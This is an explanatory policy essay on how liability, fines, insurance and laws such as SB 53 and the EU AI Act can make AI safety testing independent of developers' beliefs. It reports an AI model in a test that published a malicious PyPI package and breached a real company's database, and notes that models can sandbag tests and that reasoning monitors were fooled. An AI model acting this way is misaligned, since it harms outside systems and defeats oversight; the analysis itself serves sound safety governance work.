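# Making AI safety practices independent of developers' belief in misalignment risk

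## How a developer's view of misalignment decides what gets tested

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims or behaves in ways that its developers did not intend. This can happen because developers train a model on enormous amounts of text and then reward it for doing tasks well, rather than programming its behaviour line by line. The resulting model can act unexpectedly in situations that the training never covered, so a developer has to test it to know how it will act. Testing takes staff, computing power and time, and how much of these a developer devotes to it depends a good deal on whether it expects to find a problem.

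Expectations differ widely. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, found experts split over the gravest version of the problem, in which people lose control of AI systems and cannot easily regain it. Some consider this implausible; others think even human extinction a plausible outcome. (They also use the word "misalignment" more broadly, for conflict with the intentions of users or of society as well as of developers.)

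An incident from 2026 shows what misalignment can look like. Anthropic was testing the hacking skills of one of its Claude models, Claude Mythos 5, with a fictional scenario in which the model had to retrieve a secret from a target machine. The instructions said it had no internet access, but because of a configuration error it did. According to Anthropic's account that September, the model tried to get an email address, which required a phone number, so it looked for cryptocurrency to buy a number. When that failed, it used a free throwaway email service to open an account on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software, and published three versions of a malicious package there. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a real security company's database.

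The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that the episode was a simulation. Anthropic's researchers then re-ran it from points partway through the episode, editing the evidence it saw. When there were clearer signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged more often that it might do harm but still attacked, and it stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Anthropic attributed the behavior to biased reasoning and recklessness. It found no hidden agenda, since the model worked alone, did not conceal what it did, and tried only to finish the exercise.

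The hacking exercise was an evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. A safeguard is a technical or organisational precaution that reduces the chance or size of harm. One safeguard, cutting the test environment off from the internet, failed in this exercise. Anthropic's released models also have a filter that blocks hacking attempts, but the company had left it off, as is usual in tests of hacking skill.

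### Three reasons to take less care

Suppose a precaution costs C. Whether it looks worth buying depends on the size of the harm it guards against, H, and on the probability p that misalignment would lead to that harm. It also depends on r, the fraction of the harm that acting now would prevent and a later repair would not, and on s, the share of the harm that the developer itself would end up paying for. A developer that consults only its own accounts buys the precaution when

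p × r × s × H > C

In an invented example, a $10 billion harm has a 1% probability, half of it can be prevented only by acting now, and a tenth of it would fall on the developer. Acting now would then save the developer an expected $5 million. A testing programme that costs $20 million looks like a waste of money to the developer, although it would prevent an expected $50 million of harm overall.

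A developer can get a small number on the left by thinking that misalignment is unlikely (a small p), that engineers can fix it once it appears (a small r), or that other people will bear the harm (a small s). A developer is dismissive if it puts p or r close to zero, judging the risk too small, or too easily fixed later, to justify costly precautions now.

Yann LeCun is the best-known proponent of the view that the risk is improbable. He shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, was Meta's chief AI scientist and now runs his own company, AMI Labs. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the year's rogue-agent incidents did not worry him either, including one in July in which OpenAI's agents hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said, and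 he blamed the sandboxes, the sealed-off environments that were supposed to contain them. He gave more reasons in Seoul on October 12, as 박 (2026) reported for the Korean outlet iNews24 in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He argued that outside mathematics and software, today's AI mostly reproduces knowledge people have already gathered, that developers can tune language models away from dangerous answers, and that progress comes gradually across many fields, so no all-powerful system will suddenly appear. He added that, given proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. That condition is demanding, since aircraft makers do not decide for themselves whether a jet needs certifying.

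Other people arrive at a low probability because they find the evidence for a high one weak. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of the AI company Mechanize, respond to critics who say their work will destroy the world. They treat Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as the closest thing to a canonical case for catastrophe, and object that it lacks the evidence its title promises. *Alignment will happen by default*, a blog post, disputes the classic theory that heavy training towards an imperfect measure of success should leave a model valuing things that people do not. Developers have applied more and more such training to language models, and according to the post the models have only got better at doing what their developers intend. This is fair evidence against the older theory, but it may not hold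 for much stronger systems, and incidents like the one at PyPI fit poorly with the claim that models have only improved.

Some people who have worked on misalignment for years think engineers can fix it as it appears. Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit a job in AI safety because he saw "no point" in more speculative research in the field. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* he argues that "we can fail at it many times and still be OK". New models need enormous capital, improve rather slowly during training and have so far progressed smoothly, so he thinks no single model will gain a decisive lead over everyone before its makers can correct it. Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, makes a related case: "We can evolve our mitigations and safeguards incrementally with our models."

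Leike still takes the risk seriously, though. He also said that researchers were still doing alignment "on easy mode", because the models were not yet really superhuman, and that the problem, though solvable, had not yet been solved. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, thinks the size of the risk depends heavily on how hard people try to reduce it. If he is right, a developer that cites a reassuring estimate to justify doing less may be relying on precautions that the forecaster assumed someone would take.

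Fixing a fault later also requires someone to notice it. Anthropic found four incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during tests. One happened in January 2026, but the company didn't discover it until August, so for seven months nobody could have fixed anything in response.

A developer can be indifferent to harm that falls on others without holding any opinion about misalignment. Bengio and colleagues describe this as a market failure in which companies have less reason to pay for preventing harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. The fifteen systems that installed the malicious package belonged to outsiders. A developer could put the probability of such harm at 10%, or at 50%, and still underspend on prevention if it expected never to pay for the damage. Unlike p and r, s depends on law and contracts, which other people can change without changing the developer's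 mind.

### Four decisions

When safety practices are voluntary, a developer's beliefs about misalignment influence whether it tests, how hard it looks, which results it considers worrying, and whether it delays a release because of them.

Many developers now publish a safety framework, a plan that lists the risks they test for and what they will do when a model crosses some threshold. Bengio and colleagues note that these frameworks differ in which risks they cover. Even developers who worry about misalignment don't test for dangers they haven't thought of. Before the 2026 incidents, Anthropic had never run a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its permitted scope, and its pre-release audits did not reveal misalignment this severe. A developer that considers misalignment fanciful has even less reason to design such a test.

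A developer's view of misalignment can also keep others from testing its systems. At the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, four major developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. Politico reported in late April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute the agreed access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

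A developer's view of misalignment can affect how much effort goes into elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full abilities or its bad behaviour. This effort matters because a cursory test of a dangerous model and a thorough test of a safe one can both find no problems. Models can also underperform when tested, and Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use.

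Searching for incidents can take considerable effort. Anthropic first scanned roughly 141,000 records of test runs and found three incidents. While assembling files for METR, an outside evaluator it had engaged to investigate, staff found a batch that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. An automated first pass selected 9.2 million of these for Claude to review, and nothing else of similar severity came up.

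Asking the model was not a reliable way to find problems. Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when the researchers told it that no outside observer would see the answer. Automated monitoring was not reliable either. A monitor that reads models' reasoning would have missed the PyPI attack because it accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation. A developer that expects to find no problems will stop looking earlier than Anthropic did, and will then treat finding none as support for its expectation.

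A developer's view of misalignment affects which results it considers worrying. On July 30 Anthropic described its first three incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, largely because the models had repeatedly said that their targets were simulated. By September it had dropped that interpretation of the same attacks, having analysed them more thoroughly and decided that it should not have relied on the models' statements about what they believed.

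LeCun blamed the similar incidents at OpenAI on bad sandboxes. He is right about part of the cause, at least if Anthropic's case is a guide, since Anthropic says its own incidents would not have happened in properly isolated environments. They disagree about whether a model should behave well when the isolation fails. Anthropic says it should, so it treats the attacks as a fault in the model. Someone who thinks the sandbox is the whole problem will fix only the sandbox.

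Developers also have to judge how concerning a measured rate of misbehaviour is. In a replica of the faulty exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, misbehaved in such tests about 30% of the time. Anthropic wrote that uncertainty about its own set-up made it hard to know how concerning the 30% was. A threshold fixed in advance would help, but developers choose the thresholds too, and not always with confidence. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) quotes Anthropic as "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company instead keeps a list of worrying capabilities in this field, which it shows only to selected organisations.

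Whether to delay a release is usually the expensive decision. A developer that holds a model back for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious competitor, as Bengio and colleagues point out, so C includes the lost sales as well as the cost of the tests. Anthropic counts both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 among its production models, though it calls the rates at which they misbehaved concerning. It thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is instructing Claude to carry out a cyberattack, and its released models have safeguards that the test versions lacked. In the replica, the newer models did harm only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. These may well be good reasons not to delay, but the company weighing them would also have lost sales by delaying.

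Governments first asked developers for commitments. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and China's Zhipu, agreed to assess their most capable models for severe risks, set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and publish a safety framework. In the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy a model at all. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) describes the commitments as voluntary, and it left each company to set its own thresholds and judge whether a model had crossed them. Twelve companies published or updated frameworks in 2025. Lawmakers then built on these frameworks. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, explains that California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and fines them if they break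 it, while the European Union and New York have passed binding rules of their own. Even a developer that must follow its framework can commit to very little in it if it sees no risk to guard against. It is therefore still a question whether legislators, courts, insurers or customers can take the four decisions out of the developer's hands.

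## What makes a safety measure independent of the developer's belief

Suppose a new law made AI developers pay for all the harm their systems cause, instead of a tenth of it. In the inequality p × r × s × H > C, the share s would rise tenfold, and so would the left-hand side. But that side still depends on p, the developer's own estimate of the probability of harm. A developer whose p is a hundred times lower than other people's may well still decide that the precaution isn't worth its cost, and a developer whose p is zero would have no more reason to take it than before.

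A belief-independent measure gives even a developer that thinks the risk is negligible a reason to take a precaution. A measure qualifies if a developer that puts the probability of misalignment at zero would still lose something by skipping the precaution.

Whether a safety measure is independent of the developer's belief depends largely on what triggers the penalty. *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (Shavell, 2003) sorts legal interventions by their timing. The state can stop an act beforehand, punish the act once someone has committed it, or wait and punish the harm. A fine on a hotel for having no sprinklers is a conduct-based penalty (Shavell's term is "act-based"), because an inspector can impose it even if the hotel has never had a fire. Damages paid to a guest hurt in a fire are a harm-based penalty, because the hotel would owe nothing without the fire.

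Under a harm-based penalty S, a developer that puts the probability of harm at p expects to pay p × S, so a precaution that lowers its estimate from p₀ to p₁ is worth (p₀ − p₁) × S to it. Under a conduct-based penalty F, a developer that skips the precaution expects to pay q × F, where q is the chance that someone catches it breaking the rule, and the probability of harm does not appear in that expression.

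### A worked example

In the earlier example, the harm was $10 billion and the safeguards cost $20 million. Suppose outside experts put the probability of harm at 1% without the safeguards and 0.2% with them. By their estimates, the safeguards save 0.8% of $10 billion, or $80 million in expectation, four times their cost. The developer's estimates are a hundred times lower, at 0.01% and 0.002%, so it expects the safeguards to save only $0.8 million and declines to adopt them.

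That is what happens under strict liability, which makes a developer pay for harm it causes, however careful it was. The developer would owe the full $10 billion and still wouldn't make the purchase. A court could award more than the harm, but for 0.008% of the award to reach $20 million, the award would have to be $250 billion, 25 times the harm. Few companies could pay that. A company is judgment-proof when it cannot pay the full damages it could owe, and the part it cannot pay does not deter it.

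Even a developer that agreed with the experts would need at least $2.5 billion to lose for harm-based damages to influence its decision, since 0.8% of anything less is under $20 million. In Shavell's smaller example, an act brings someone a gain of 50 and has a 10% chance of causing a harm of 1,000. A penalty for the harm deters only people with at least 500 to lose, while a penalty for the act itself deters anyone with at least 50 to lose.

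Negligence looks more promising. It makes a developer liable only if it took less care than the standard a court sets. The court can use the experts' numbers and hold that a careful developer would have bought the safeguards. Complying is also worth more than under strict liability, because a developer that meets the standard owes nothing even if harm occurs through the remaining 0.2% risk. But nobody can sue until there is harm, and the developer puts the chance of harm without safeguards at 0.01%. It therefore expects ignoring the court's standard to cost 0.01% of $10 billion, or $1 million, and won't spend $20 million to avoid that.

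Now suppose a law requires the safeguards, sets a fine of $40 million for going without them, and gives inspectors a 50% chance of noticing. Skipping them costs an expected $20 million, exactly what they cost to buy. The developer just breaks even, and a slightly larger fine or a few more inspections would tip it towards buying. Here is what avoiding each penalty is worth to developers with different beliefs, in millions of dollars, when the safeguards cost 20:

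| Developer's estimates compared with the experts' | Strict liability | Negligence | $40 million fine, 50% detection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The same | 80 | 100 | 20 |
| 4 times lower | 20 | 25 | 20 |
| 5 times lower | 16 | 20 | 20 |
| 100 times lower | 0.8 | 1 | 20 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 20 |

So liability can work despite some disagreement about the risk. In this example, it still works on a developer whose risk estimate is a third of the experts', which may be true of many developers. It stops working when the developer's estimate is around four or five times lower than theirs. If safeguards were cheaper relative to the harm they prevent, liability would work across a wider range of disagreement.

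In theory, a large enough penalty for harm could make up for almost any disagreement about risk. *The structure of fines in the light of political competition* (Langlais and Obidzinski, 2014) models a government and a population that disagree about how likely an act is to cause harm. If the government fines the act, the best fine is its own estimate of the expected harm divided by the chance of catching the offender, so the offender's estimate doesn't affect it. If the government fines the harm, the best fine is the size of the harm multiplied by the ratio of the government's probability estimate to the offender's, again divided by the chance of catching the offender. With a ratio of 100 and certain detection, the fine on the harm would be $1 trillion in the example. (A penalty of 25 times the harm is enough to make the developer adopt the safeguards. At 100 times, the developer values them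 at $80 million, as the experts do.) In the model, the two fines deter equally well if offenders are rich enough to pay either. In practice, a company can't pay more than it has, and no multiple of the harm will deter a developer that estimates the risk at zero.

By the same formula, the right fine for skipping the safeguards is $160 million, the experts' $80 million divided by one half. A fine of $40 million is enough only because the lawmaker knows that the safeguards cost $20 million. If the lawmaker had guessed $20 million and the true cost were $30 million, the developer would keep skipping the safeguards and pay the fine when caught.

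### What economists found when they let people disagree

The standard theory of accident law assumes that everyone knows the true probabilities of accidents. On that assumption, strict liability and negligence produce the same level of care, as Shavell's survey *Liability for Accidents* (2005) explains. Under strict liability, people must pay for every accident they cause, so they minimise the total cost of precautions and expected harm, which is also what society wants minimised. Under negligence, they take the care the court requires because falling short would cost them more than complying.

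*Efficient liability law when parties genuinely disagree* (Franzoni, 2022) drops the assumption. In its model, an injurer and a victim agree on the size of the harm, h, and on c(x), the cost of taking precautions at level x, but they disagree about the probability of harm at that level. The injurer thinks it is pI(x) and the victim thinks it is pV(x), and each view is compatible with the evidence. Each knows that the other disagrees, and neither changes their mind.

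Under strict liability with damages d, the injurer chooses x to minimise

c(x) + pI(x) × d

so it stops adding precautions when, by its own estimate, another dollar of them saves less than a dollar of damages. Under negligence the lawmaker sets a required level of care. An injurer that complies pays nothing if there is an accident, which leaves the victim bearing the risk, so Franzoni has the lawmaker choose the level that minimises

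c(x) + pV(x) × h

The effect of strict liability depends on the injurer's beliefs, while the effect of negligence depends on the victim's. Negligence would therefore be independent of the developer's belief, and it would be convenient because courts already apply it.

The result depends on the injurer choosing to comply. Franzoni's condition for this is that the injurer must believe meeting the standard costs less than ignoring it and facing liability. In the running example, meeting the standard costs $20 million and ignoring it seems to cost $1 million, so the condition fails. Franzoni recognises that it can fail when the injurer thinks that harm is very unlikely and that precautions do little to reduce it, which describes the dismissive developer well. But he sets this case aside because, he says, a lawmaker would then prefer strict liability anyway.

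The reason is that Franzoni looks for the rule that injurer and victim would both choose, each judging by their own beliefs. If the developer promises to pay $10 billion for any harm, it thinks the promise costs $1 million, and the victims expect no loss because they will be fully compensated. The total cost, as the two sides see it, is $1 million. Under negligence with full compliance, the total would be $40 million, made up of $20 million for the safeguards and $20 million for the harm the victims still expect. By this standard, the best outcome is for the developer to skip the safeguards.

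This makes sense for a dented car. But it assumes that the developer can pay and that victims don't mind being harmed as long as they are paid afterwards, and neither is plausible for the catastrophes that people worry about with misalignment. Franzoni also finds that damages should exceed the harm when the injurer is the more optimistic party, and he mentions AI as a field where this might suit both wary consumers and industry. Victims value the promise of extra damages highly because they think harm is more likely, while the injurer thinks the promise costs little. The extra damages raise the injurer's level of care, but in the example they would have to reach 25 times the harm before the developer bought anything.

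An optimist may take too much care as well as too little. How much an injurer spends depends on how far it thinks precautions will reduce the probability of harm, and it can expect a large reduction even if it thinks the probability is low to begin with. Imagine a developer that puts the risk at 0.9% without the safeguards and at zero with them. Both figures are lower than the experts', yet the developer expects the safeguards to save $90 million where the experts expect $80 million, so it would pay up to $10 million more than the safeguards are worth. The legal scholar Eric Posner had earlier reached the general result that optimism can lead to either error, and Franzoni's model allows for both.

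Franzoni also considers cases where the injurer thinks modest precautions make an activity safe, while the victim thinks it takes much more. A developer that believes misalignment incidents are only sandbox failures is like this injurer. Under strict liability, it might spend freely on sandboxes and nothing on the model's behaviour. Whether liability leads an optimistic developer to take more precautions thus depends on what it is optimistic about. Liability more easily influences a developer that expects to fix problems cheaply than one that expects no problems.

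A developer's precautions may also depend on how much it trusts its own risk estimate. Economists call a risk ambiguous when nobody can be sure of the odds. Franzoni discusses a 2007 model by Joshua Teitelbaum in which people who lack confidence in their estimates give low-probability risks more weight than the estimates warrant. A developer that put the risk at 0.01% but had little faith in the figure might therefore buy the safeguards, while one that felt sure of it would not. Outsiders can't tell from public statements of confidence which kind of developer a company is, so lawmakers can't know whether private doubts will make liability work.

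### Cases that test the definition

A law that fines developers for failing to manage the catastrophic risks they identify still depends on their beliefs. Although the fine is for conduct, a developer that assigns zero probability to misalignment risk will identify no such risk and can comply by doing nothing about it. To make the duty independent of the developer's belief, someone else has to write the list of risks, for example by naming loss of control as a risk that every developer must test for, whether or not it takes the idea seriously. Words like "appropriate" and "reasonable" also let the developer's belief shape the duty, unless a court or regulator decides what they require.

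A law could instead require each developer to have a safety team of a certain size, with a certain share of the company's computing power. Inspectors can count staff and read invoices, so even a developer that thinks the team is pointless must pay for it. But inspectors will find it much harder to tell whether the team is any good, or whether anybody acts on its findings. In Shavell's survey, for example, a court cannot make checking the rear-view mirror part of the standard of care because it cannot tell how often a driver does it. In the standard theory, strict liability encourages such hidden precautions by making drivers pay for every crash, though this gives them a reason to check their mirrors only if they think a crash is possible.

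Belief-independent measures are limited because a conduct-based penalty influences only conduct that someone can observe. A harm-based penalty can influence the rest, but only if the developer believes in the harm. Elicitation depends largely on persistence and imagination, which are hard to observe, so much of it is left to developers' own belief in the harm. A required team might help if its members take misalignment more seriously than their managers do. The law would then rely on employees' judgement, and its effect would depend heavily on whether they could delay a release or only write a memo.

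A conduct-based penalty works whatever the developer believes about misalignment, provided that the developer thinks enforcement is likely enough. The developer estimates q, the chance of getting caught, itself. If it puts q at 1%, a $40 million fine has an expected cost of only $0.4 million, and the fine would have to be $2 billion for complying to break even.

That is still an improvement, because a regulator can change q. If it inspects more often, publishes the results and fines a competitor, a company that had thought the rules would not be enforced will learn otherwise within a year or two. Evidence about the probability of a catastrophe, by contrast, may arrive only with the catastrophe. Regulators can also choose rules whose violation is obvious. Anyone can see whether a developer has published a required document, so q is close to 1 for that rule, but it is far more difficult to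 see how hard the developer tried in its tests.

Where penalties are unlikely to work, Shavell recommends prevention. If people who pollute a reservoir are hard to catch, a fence can keep them out. The state does something similar when it refuses to let a nuclear plant operate. For AI, the nearest equivalent is requiring a licence to release a model. But a licence stops only developers that expect consequences for ignoring it, unless someone also controls something they need. For example, a customer who won't pay without a safety certificate controls money the developer needs. The developer doesn't have to estimate its chances of getting caught, because it can see that it has lost the sale.

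### Whose estimate takes the developer's place

Somebody has to decide which precautions are worth requiring, and each kind of measure gives that decision to different people.

A legal duty to test depends on the estimates of legislators, who choose which risks justify the expense, and of regulators, who fill in the details and decide whom to inspect. The state's estimate matters even more with a corrective tax, under which a company pays the expected cost of the harm it might do, whether or not the harm happens. In the example, the tax would be $100 million without the safeguards and $20 million with them, so buying them saves $80 million, whatever the developer believes. The law professor Gabriel Weil likes such taxes in general but doubts that they suit AI. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, he pointed out that a tonne of carbon dioxide does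 the same damage whoever emits it, while two AI systems of the same size can differ greatly in risk. He said that nobody can yet measure that risk before release, and that if somebody could, the state might as well decide directly whether to allow the release.

Legislators answer to voters, and Langlais and Obidzinski modeled what happens when voters set the penalties. Two candidates compete by proposing a type of fine and an amount. When voters think harm is less likely than the government does, fines on conduct win. But the amount then depends on the voters' estimate rather than the government's, so if voters expect little harm, the fine ends up below its best level. A dismissive public could therefore choose the right kind of penalty but set it too low.

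Under negligence law, a court decides after the harm what a careful developer would have done, but the developer decides beforehand whether to worry about the court's judgment. Negligence therefore depends on both judgments, and in the example the developer's prevails.

Compulsory insurance brings in an underwriter, who prices the policy, and Weil proposes it partly for this reason. When Daniel Filan asked him in an interview whether liability could work on people who disagree about the risk, Weil conceded that liability alone would not worry Yann LeCun, then at Meta, very much. If the law also requires insurance, the developer has to convince an insurer, "a much more cautious actor", that it isn't creating risk. An underwriter who shared the experts' view would want about $100 million to cover the example's harm without safeguards and about $20 million with them. The insurance has to be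 compulsory because a developer that expects to owe $1 million won't volunteer to pay $100 million.

Shavell notes that a teenager may not realise how dangerous a motorboat is to swimmers, and that holding the parents liable makes use of what they know. Lenders can also refuse to fund a borrower whose accidents they might have to pay for. Business customers are well placed to demand safety measures because they can refuse to buy, but they will make demands only about the risks that worry them. A bank choosing a chatbot may worry more about leaked account details than about the loss of human control.

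Industry standards rely on the judgement of a developer's competitors, who are the most likely of all possible substitutes to make the same mistake as the developer. A standard will require more of a company than it would have done by itself if that company is alone in dismissing misalignment, but if most of the industry shares its view, the people who write the standard will share it too.

### The objection that such measures are not neutral

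A measure can be independent of the developer's belief without being neutral about who is right. A legislature that requires $20 million of safeguards is in effect judging that the experts' estimate of 1% is better than the developer's 0.01%. Legislators and experts can be wrong, and if the developer is right, the law has made it spend $20 million to save an expected $0.8 million.

People who favour liability often argue that it automatically scales with the risk and leaves the choice of precautions to AI companies. LawAI, a legal think tank, makes this argument in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), its comment on a Californian policy report, and adds that the companies are often best placed to find cost-effective precautions. In the AXRP interview, Weil argued that writing prescriptive rules takes more knowledge than imposing liability, because whoever writes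 them has to work out the right precautions as well as the size of the risk, and he did not think Congress knew better than OpenAI's staff.

Shavell's analysis partly supports them. When the state knows less than private parties about how dangerous an act is, he favours waiting until harm occurs, because the harm is itself evidence of danger. His example is a live wire left exposed by someone who knows better than any official how likely a passer-by is to step on it. When the state knows more, he favours acting early. If officials know that an insecticide causes cancer and its users don't, the threat of paying damages won't stop them from using it. He adds that the state could instead tell users about the risk, though this is sometimes costly or impossible. Information is also less likely to help with a developer that has read the same research as everyone else and drawn a different conclusion.

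AI developers resemble the owner of the wire in some ways and the users of the insecticide in others. They know far more than any government about how their models work and what a given safeguard would cost. But they don't necessarily know more about the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened, and they have a commercial interest in a low estimate. Leaving the estimate to insurers doesn't guarantee accuracy either. LawAI warns that insurers are unlikely to model AI risks well, and that they did little to reduce their customers' exposure when they tried to play a similar role in cybersecurity.

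The best reply to the objection is that other people bear the risk. If a developer risked only its own money, there would be a good case for letting it act on its own estimate, however eccentric. But Weil describes the central problem of frontier AI as an externality, a harm that falls on people other than those who cause it. In the interview he imagined a company with a 50% chance of making $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. The company might reasonably take that bet, even though it would be a bad one for everyone else. Franzoni reaches a related conclusion about negligence: when the victim will bear the risk, courts should apply the "reasonable person" standard from the perspective of those who might be harmed.

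This explains why the developer's estimate should not settle the matter. It does not show that the experts' estimate is correct, and the people at risk also disagree with one another. Franzoni proposes averaging their beliefs, which would make the standard stricter in countries where people worry more about the risk.

A lawmaker who can't tell whether the developer or the experts are right can still compare the two mistakes. Requiring the safeguards when the developer is right wastes $19.2 million. Leaving them out when the experts are right loses $60 million, which is the $80 million of harm the safeguards would have prevented minus their cost. On these numbers, the requirement is worth having if the lawmaker gives the experts at least about a one-in-four chance of being right. The threshold would be higher if the safeguards cost more or delayed useful products, and a lawmaker who thought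 the experts were probably cranks should not impose them.

The comparison also favours requiring tests before particular safeguards. A legislature has to know that a safeguard works before ordering it, but it can order a test knowing only that the question is worth asking. A properly conducted test will help to show whose estimate was closer.

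## Legal duties to evaluate models and publish safety plans

Legislatures have mostly ordered something weaker than a test. The laws they have passed for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, ask above all for a written plan. A planning duty makes a developer write a safety framework, publish it and follow it. A testing duty makes it look for particular dangers that somebody else has chosen. An approval duty bars it from releasing a model until somebody else agrees. They differ in who ends up making each of the four decisions about testing:

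| Decision | Planning duty | Testing duty | Approval duty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whether to test for a danger | Developer, unless the law names the danger | Lawmaker or regulator | Regulator |
| How hard to look | Developer | Mostly the developer | Whoever runs the tests |
| Which results are worrying | Developer | Usually the developer | Regulator |
| Whether to delay a release | Developer | Usually the developer | Regulator |

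Real statutes mix these duties, so the table is only a rough guide to any one of them.

### Plans that developers write for themselves

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The law lists a model evading the control of its developer or user as one way this could happen. A large developer's framework must explain how the company assesses and reduces such risks, and how it handles the risk that a model used inside the company will get around human oversight.

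A developer in California can't leave loss of control out of its plan just because it finds the idea fanciful. But it can still write a plan that requires almost nothing of it, because the statute makes it describe how it sets thresholds but lets it choose them. For instance, it could comply fully by promising to act only once a model can copy itself to another company's servers and survive there for a month, and by testing for that once a year.

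*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, explains that lawmakers deliberately let companies design their own practices because companies hold much of the technical expertise. Companies disclose the evidence behind those practices, and government bodies check their claims. California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed the frameworks should be.

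The safety frameworks that companies had published by late 2025 were thin. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve of them against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries, covering how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks and governs that process. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Almost none quantified how much risk the company would tolerate, specified the capability level at which it would pause development, or described a systematic search for risks that nobody had thought of yet. The scores apply only to the documents, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. But these omissions matter under a legal duty to plan, because the duty makes the document enforceable and a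 court can't enforce a risk tolerance that the company never stated.

The first public accusation under SB 53 shows how much compliance can depend on the wording of a developer's own safety framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had treated as reaching the "High" level of hacking ability in its framework. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring safeguards against misalignment at that level, and said OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require those safeguards only when a model with high hacking ability could also work alone for long periods. It did not think GPT-5.3-Codex could do so, and told Fortune it was confident it had complied. The state attorney general's office would not say whether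 it was investigating.

Both sides were arguing about a sentence that OpenAI wrote, and OpenAI's reply relied on its own judgement of how autonomous its model was. The third of the four decisions, which results count as worrying, therefore stayed with the developer even after the law had made the plan binding. The case also suggests that a planning duty gives companies a reason to promise little, because the more they promise, the more they can be accused of breaking. Had OpenAI's framework never mentioned safeguards against misalignment, the Midas Project would have had no broken commitment to allege. A developer that dismisses misalignment risk has no reason to promise a lot.

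SB 53 also lets a developer change its promises, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its framework and dropped a 2023 pledge never to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Anthropic takes misalignment risk seriously, so companies that take it less seriously are likely to use the same freedom at least as readily.

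SB 53 also makes developers report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them, but this covers only some misaligned behavior. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception counts only if the model deceives its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded to PyPI injured nobody, and the model hid nothing from Anthropic, so the company probably had no duty to report it under either definition. And since the deadline runs from discovery, a developer that doesn't search its records, perhaps because it doubts that misalignment is a risk, has nothing to report. Ziosi writes that California still has to fix how the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

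New York and Illinois have followed California closely. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and The Paypers, a trade publication, reported in November 2026 that the state had opened registration for covered developers. They will also have to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours.

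The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further than California's law. It would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. A court could have overruled a developer's judgment about which risks were acceptable, though the developer would not have needed anyone's approval before release. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a version much closer to California's, with fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations.

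Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It adds a requirement for annual independent audits from 2028, which the law firm Morrison Foerster described in July 2026 as the first in any state. An auditor can catch a company that ignores its safety plan, but whether the auditor can do anything about a weak plan depends on the standard the law sets for the audit.

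### Tests that the European Union requires

The EU AI Act comes closer to a testing duty. Article 55 requires a company that offers a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" (in practice, one of the most capable) to evaluate it with standardised, state-of-the-art methods. These must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The company must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine companies for breaching them since August 2026. Models already on the market by August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

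The article is short, and a Code of Practice published in July 2025 fills in the details. A company that signs its safety and security chapter agrees to assess four risks for every covered model: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive hacking; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It therefore has to assess loss of control whether or not it believes the risk is real. The Code also covers elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full capabilities during testing, and testers must guard against a model deliberately underperforming.

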